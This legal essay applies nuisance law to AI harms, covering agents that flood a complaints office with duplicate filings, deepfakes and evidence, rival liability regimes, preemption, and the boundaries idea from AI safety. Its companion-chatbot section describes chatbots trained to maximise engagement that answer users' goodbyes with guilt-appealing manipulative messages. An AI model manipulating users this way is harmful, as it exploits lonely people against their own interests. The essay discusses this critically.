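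The questions about conduct combine the excuse for ordinary and considerate conduct from *Fearn*, an English case, with the rule about cheap precautions from the American Restatement. If a company does something unusual and cannot prevent the harm cheaply, it has to pay for the harm but may carry on. If the conduct is ordinary and considerate and no cheap precaution exists, the victims have to put up with the harm. That is hard on them, but the same rule lets them repair their own houses even when the work disturbs their neighbours.

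Asking the questions in this order also saves money. A judge can usually decide from the complaint whether someone has lost only customers, but dividing responsibility among five companies may require months of expert evidence.

### A cheap translator and a flooded office

A translation service that takes a freelance translator's clients by charging less passes every test in this procedure, because she has lost only business. The service would not pass if it posted fake reviews accusing her of mistranslating contracts, because the law protects her reputation and the service would be driving clients away from her instead of attracting them.

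Under this procedure, competition from AI is not a nuisance. Many people will think that is the wrong answer, because the loss to workers may be enormous. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, list effects on the labour market among the systemic risks of general-purpose AI, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes the replacement of human labour among the possible externalities that a tax might address. Neither classification makes competition a nuisance. A legislature can still insure workers against falling wages, and pay for it from general taxation, without deciding that anybody wronged them.

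The procedure leads to a very different result when AI agents overwhelm a public office. Suppose a city's housing complaints office can handle 2,000 complaints a week and residents used to file 1,600. A company then offers a free agent that photographs a fault, files a complaint, and refiles it in new words every day until someone replies. The agent adds 4,000 duplicates a week. If the staff take complaints in the order they arrive, they reach only about 570 new problems a week, and the backlog grows by 3,600 complaints a week.

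Residents share the office, and the loss is staff time rather than customers' business. Each resident may suffer only a delay, but the delays are considered together because the office can't restore service for just one resident. For a family without heating in January, the delay would be substantial even on its own. Complaining to the city is ordinary, but sending the same complaint every day is inconsiderate.

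The company could also prevent the harm cheaply. If each duplicate takes six minutes and staff time costs $40 an hour, the duplicates cost the city $16,000 a week, or about $830,000 a year. A program that checks whether the user's complaint is already in the queue might cost $50,000. The company's records show how many complaints its agents sent, so a court can determine the company's share of the harm.

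Americans have a constitutional right to petition the government, and courts protect even selfish petitions unless they are shams. The city should therefore ask for an order that stops the duplicates but leaves every resident free to complain once about each fault. The office could also impose that limit itself, and probably should try that before suing. A lawsuit is worthwhile if the company keeps evading the limit or if the city wants its $830,000 back.

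### A companion built to keep people talking

Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot to maximise the time users spend with it. Some lonely users stop sleeping, and a few become seriously ill. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) reports dozens of lawsuits linking psychotic breakdowns and suicides to AI assistance.

The law protects health, and these harms are substantial. But the user is a customer, and nuisance law mainly helps strangers. Balkin would place the company's duty to its users under good faith, and his central example of bad faith, winning people's trust and then working against their interests, fits this case quite well. Negligence and product liability could also cover the users' injuries. Nuisance reasoning is more useful for people who never signed up, such as the staff and other patients of a crowded psychiatric ward. However, their claim has the same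 weakness as New Mexico's evidence about hospitals in the Meta case, and a court that followed Rhode Island's lead paint ruling would probably reject it.

If a court accepts the public claim, the company's conduct will be hard to excuse. Building products to hold people's attention is common, but showing consideration for others is a separate requirement. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School reported in 2025 that popular companion apps answered more than a third of users' goodbyes with a manipulative message, such as an appeal to guilt. A company could stop sending these messages and lose almost nothing except some of the time users spend on its app.

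Changing what the model learns to maximise costs more. Suppose the change would lose the company $12 million a year in subscriptions but prevent 600 breakdowns that each need $25,000 of treatment, a total of $15 million. The change would be worth making, and the net gain to society would be more than the $3 million difference, because users who cancel will spend their $12 million on something else, which means much of the company's loss is not a loss to society.

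The company runs the chatbot itself, so a court could easily assign responsibility for the design. The court could order the company to stop training the chatbot on how many minutes users spend with it, and to stop it from arguing with users who want to leave. The speech objections from the Meta case would come up here too.

### Doubtful recordings

A video of a landlord hitting a tenant used to be strong evidence. Once convincing fakes are common, the landlord can claim the real video is fake, an advantage law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the liar's dividend. Insurers, newspapers and police forces face similar doubts.

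The shared interest is clearest in court, because everyone needs courts to be able to establish facts, even though nobody has a right to have other people believe their recordings. The harm also goes beyond lost business. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* points out that content is cheap to produce, while the costs of checking it and repairing trust shift to users, platforms and public institutions. If a state's courts had to pay an expert $3,000 to examine each of 500 disputed recordings a year, they would spend $1.5 million.

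Nobody can say whose fault that bill is. The makers of convincing fakes contribute to it, but so do honest film studios and journalists who warn their readers about fakes. A video that nobody submits to a court may still make jurors more suspicious of the next one they see. An earlier work on societal harm, excerpted in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), observes that such harm often appears only in the longer term, which makes both the harm and its cause harder to identify. By the time the harm appears, some of the companies that contributed to it may have closed.

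Nuisance reasoning therefore covers only small parts of this problem. A court could act against someone who submits hundreds of forged recordings, or against a company that advertises its generator as a way to produce evidence. A rule that applies to everyone works better for the rest. By 2025 the committee that drafts America's federal rules of evidence had such a rule in reserve. If one side offered solid grounds for thinking that AI had fabricated a recording, the other side would have to show that the recording was more likely than not genuine. Courts can use such a rule without knowing who made the fakes that caused the distrust.

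### What the rivals would do

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes making AI companies pay for certain harms even if the victim can't prove carelessness. Weil argues that negligence law has a large gap because courts don't treat declining to build a dangerous system as a reasonable precaution. This is less of a problem in nuisance law, where a judge can order even a careful company to do less. Weil would instead extend the American rule of strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which courts could do without a new statute.

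The other part of Weil's plan would use punitive damages for smaller accidents to account for the risk of disasters too large for any company or insurer to pay for. As a simplified example, suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its developer could pay at most $10 billion. The remaining $990 billion amounts to an expected $99 million a year. If the same weakness also causes three smaller accidents a year, courts could add $33 million of punitive damages to each, which would give the developer a reason to fix the weakness before the disaster. Weil accepts that this would probably take legislation, because punitive damages now require malice or recklessness and courts have never based them on harm that hasn't happened.

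This addresses the risk of an engineered virus better than nuisance law does, but it covers less of the harm that involves no physical intrusion. The rule on abnormally dangerous activities requires a risk of physical harm, so it could apply to a suicide but not to an overwhelmed complaints office. It also covers only uncommon activities, a limit that Shavell criticised.

The European Union's AI Act relies on prevention. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission can fine a developer that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act defines systemic risk to include negative effects on public health, safety and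 society as a whole, which is close to the Restatement's account of public nuisance.

A judge will usually forbid a threatened nuisance only on strong evidence that the harm is coming, but the Commission can enforce these duties without such evidence. Because the threshold depends on computing power, however, the duties may not cover a small company whose cheap agent floods an office. The Act also gives victims no compensation. As Tran notes, the EU never adopted its proposed directive on AI liability. Its revised product liability rules cover software and medically recognised psychological harm, but only for products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. A user made ill by a companion chatbot might recover damages under those rules, but a translator who had only lost income could not.

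A tax or quota works best when each unit of use does roughly the same harm. The complaints office could give every resident two free complaints a week and charge agents for any more, with an exemption for emergencies. This approach fails for the doubtful recordings. If companies generate 50 million videos a year, a charge of three cents each would raise the $1.5 million the courts need, but nearly all of it would come from harmless videos, and it would hardly deter a forger.

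In 2025, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the White House on AI, proposed private governance of AI. The government would license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers who chose to join. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball thinks tort law is a poor way to govern AI because judges and juries would decide afterward what a developer should have done, and might decide differently in different states. A private body could revise its standards every few months and employ people who understand the models.

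Ball is right that companies need clearer guidance than scattered verdicts provide, but the legal protection would hurt bystanders most. A homeowner whose deeds a fraudster forges with a certified model has no contract with the developer and had no say in choosing the certifier. Certifiers would also compete for developers' fees, so the government would have to revoke the licences of lax ones. Courts could instead treat certification as English law treats planning permission, as good evidence that a company was considerate but not as a complete defence. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a federal discussion draft of June 2026 that included a role for independent verification organisations.

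| | Translation service | Complaints office | Companion chatbot | Doubtful recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven questions | No claim | Order to stop duplicates, plus costs | Mostly other law; public claim uncertain | Claims only against clear culprits |
| Weil's liability | No claim | No claim | Possible after a suicide | No claim |
| EU systemic-risk duties | Little help | Little help | Some help if the model is large enough | Some help if the model is large enough |
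| Tax or quota | Could fund support for workers | Works well | Works badly, since minutes vary in harm | Raises money, but hardly deters forgers |
| Ball's certification | Little help | Limits on filing | Design standards, but weaker lawsuits | Labelling standards |

### Federal preemption

Any American version of these rules would need to survive preemption, the principle that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists the main federal attempts at preemption so far, none of which is a statute. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House issued a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under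 which federal law would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Colorado had replaced that Act with a weaker one in May, before any court ruled on it.

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan have introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. According to Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), this restriction concerns catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The bill would preserve generally applicable law, protections for minors and rules for businesses that deploy AI.

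Nuisance looks like generally applicable law because courts applied it to pigsties long before software. But the Institute for Law & AI warns that experts agree on little about what the phrase means in AI preemption bills, except that it excludes laws that single out AI. A developer could also cite *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), in which the US Supreme Court treated common-law duties as state "requirements" and blocked a patient's claim over a federally approved medical device. If a judge used nuisance law to order outside audits of a frontier model, the developer would call that a new substantive obligation. An order to stop filing duplicate complaints would be much safer from preemption, because it has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

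Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Frontier Act* also contains a balancing test. A developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level if the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. A model expected to produce $500 billion of benefits would pass even with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, because the expected harm is only $100 billion. Section 826(a) of the Restatement balances harm and benefit similarly. But section 826(b) can require a useful business to compensate the people it harms, and the bill's definition has no such condition.

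Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. On November 19, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would leave in force state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the technology industry wants a single national rulebook. A floor would be awkward to apply to nuisance, because nobody can tell whether a state's case law is more protective than a statute until a judge has decided the relevant case.

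### Harm that pierces no boundary

Some AI safety researchers face a similar problem when they try to specify what an AI system must never do to people. The online essay *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* starts with the example of a bacterium, which survives only if its membrane stays intact. A person has a physical boundary and, more loosely, a mental one. The essay proposes that an AI might keep people minimally safe by not piercing their boundaries, without having to learn everything they want.

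The mathematical version uses a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates a system's inside from its outside. If you know the present state of the inside and of the blanket, then knowing the outside as well should not help you predict what happens inside next. Researchers can measure any leak as

I(inside at t+1 ; outside at t | inside at t, blanket at t),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one thing tells you about another. A value of zero means that nothing has got round the blanket.

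The essay's author doubts that this covers all of safety, and asks for examples of harms that involve no piercing. One reader listed possible cases, and the researcher known as davidad assessed them. He thought that destroying all of a person's food sources without touching her body would almost surely not pierce her boundary, so he would separately require an AI to secure things like food and clean water. He thought withholding a cure would definitely not pierce it, while encasing her house in concrete probably would. He was unsure about showing her a manipulative advertisement, and called this "a weak point" of the concept.

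Some of these answers are consistent with nuisance law. Withholding a cure is usually like building the Canary Wharf tower, which only blocked a benefit. Nuisance law also offers useful additions. Repetition can turn a tolerable noise into a nuisance, so an AI could learn to count small intrusions together even if none of them pierces anything. Public nuisance would cover someone who poisoned a fishery that fed a whole town.

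Nuisance tests would still miss some harms, however. Suppose an AI system gets rich by honest trading and buys all the grain in a region. People go hungry, but the system has crossed no boundary, and under nuisance law the harm counts as a change in price. So Davidad's separate requirement to secure food would still be necessary. A test based on ordinary practice would also excuse familiar advertising, which Davidad worried is "already pretty bad".

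A deeper difficulty is that nuisance law depends on people's preferences, since a judge has to ask what ordinary people can reasonably stand. The researcher Andrew Critch, whom the essay quotes, likes boundaries because they may be more fundamental than preferences. Another reader of the essay doubted that fixing every loophole humans can find would protect anyone from a much cleverer AI that wanted to hurt them. The same doubt applies to a list of nuisance tests written in advance, whereas judges can close loopholes as they appear.

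### Three objections

Critics say nuisance is too vague to govern a new industry. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business group, argues that courts would strike down the Restatement's definition of public nuisance if a legislature passed it as a statute. It cites the Restatement's comment that a court may be acting "without an established and recognized standard" when the harm fits no traditional category and no statute prohibits it.

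Maury's *When Products Interfere* (2026) surveys the product cases and sorts them into three forms of interference to make the law more predictable. That should help, but some uncertainty will remain. A better reply is to limit what a company risks when the law is unclear. The first court to condemn a new practice could order the company to stop but award no damages for past harm, unless the company already knew about the harm or had ignored a cheap precaution. This would also answer much of Merrill's complaint about lack of warning, though some early victims would go uncompensated.

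The competence objection is that judges know too little about AI. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that legislators and regulators are in a worse position, because they have to guess where a technology is going and the largest companies help write the rules. He would rely on old, general laws that courts develop case by case. His argument is persuasive for the complaints office, where a judge can count the duplicates. It is weaker for harms that never produce a good court case, such as the growing distrust of recordings. Bengio and colleagues describe a dilemma for policymakers, who may entrench useless rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

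Judges don't always need to understand how a model works. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, say that the difficulty of seeing inside AI systems has defeated some liability scholars, but the main questions in a nuisance case are what the neighbours have to endure and what it would cost to prevent. Statistics can help when no single victim can prove what caused her illness. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) argues that some AI injuries could be proved and remedied in court at the level of a group. This requires good records, and *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* says that no system yet tracks AI harms, so the known cases are a minimum. A duty to report incidents, like the one in the EU's AI Act, would help judges decide these cases.

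The most practical objection is that state rules conflict. According to Mondaq's *States Consider Options to Curtail Public Nuisance Suits*, Montana has excluded claims over the design, sale or marketing of products from its public nuisance law. An Indiana bill would let only the state and its agencies sue, which would shut out cities, school districts and private individuals. The companion chatbot's maker might therefore face a large order in New Mexico and no public nuisance claim in Montana.

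How much disagreement among states matters depends on the remedy. States can disagree about call limits or duplicate filings without much trouble, but not about how a company trains a model it offers in all of them. Congress could reasonably reserve orders about training for federal law and leave the rest to the states, if it also gave people harmed by a model's training a way to claim compensation.
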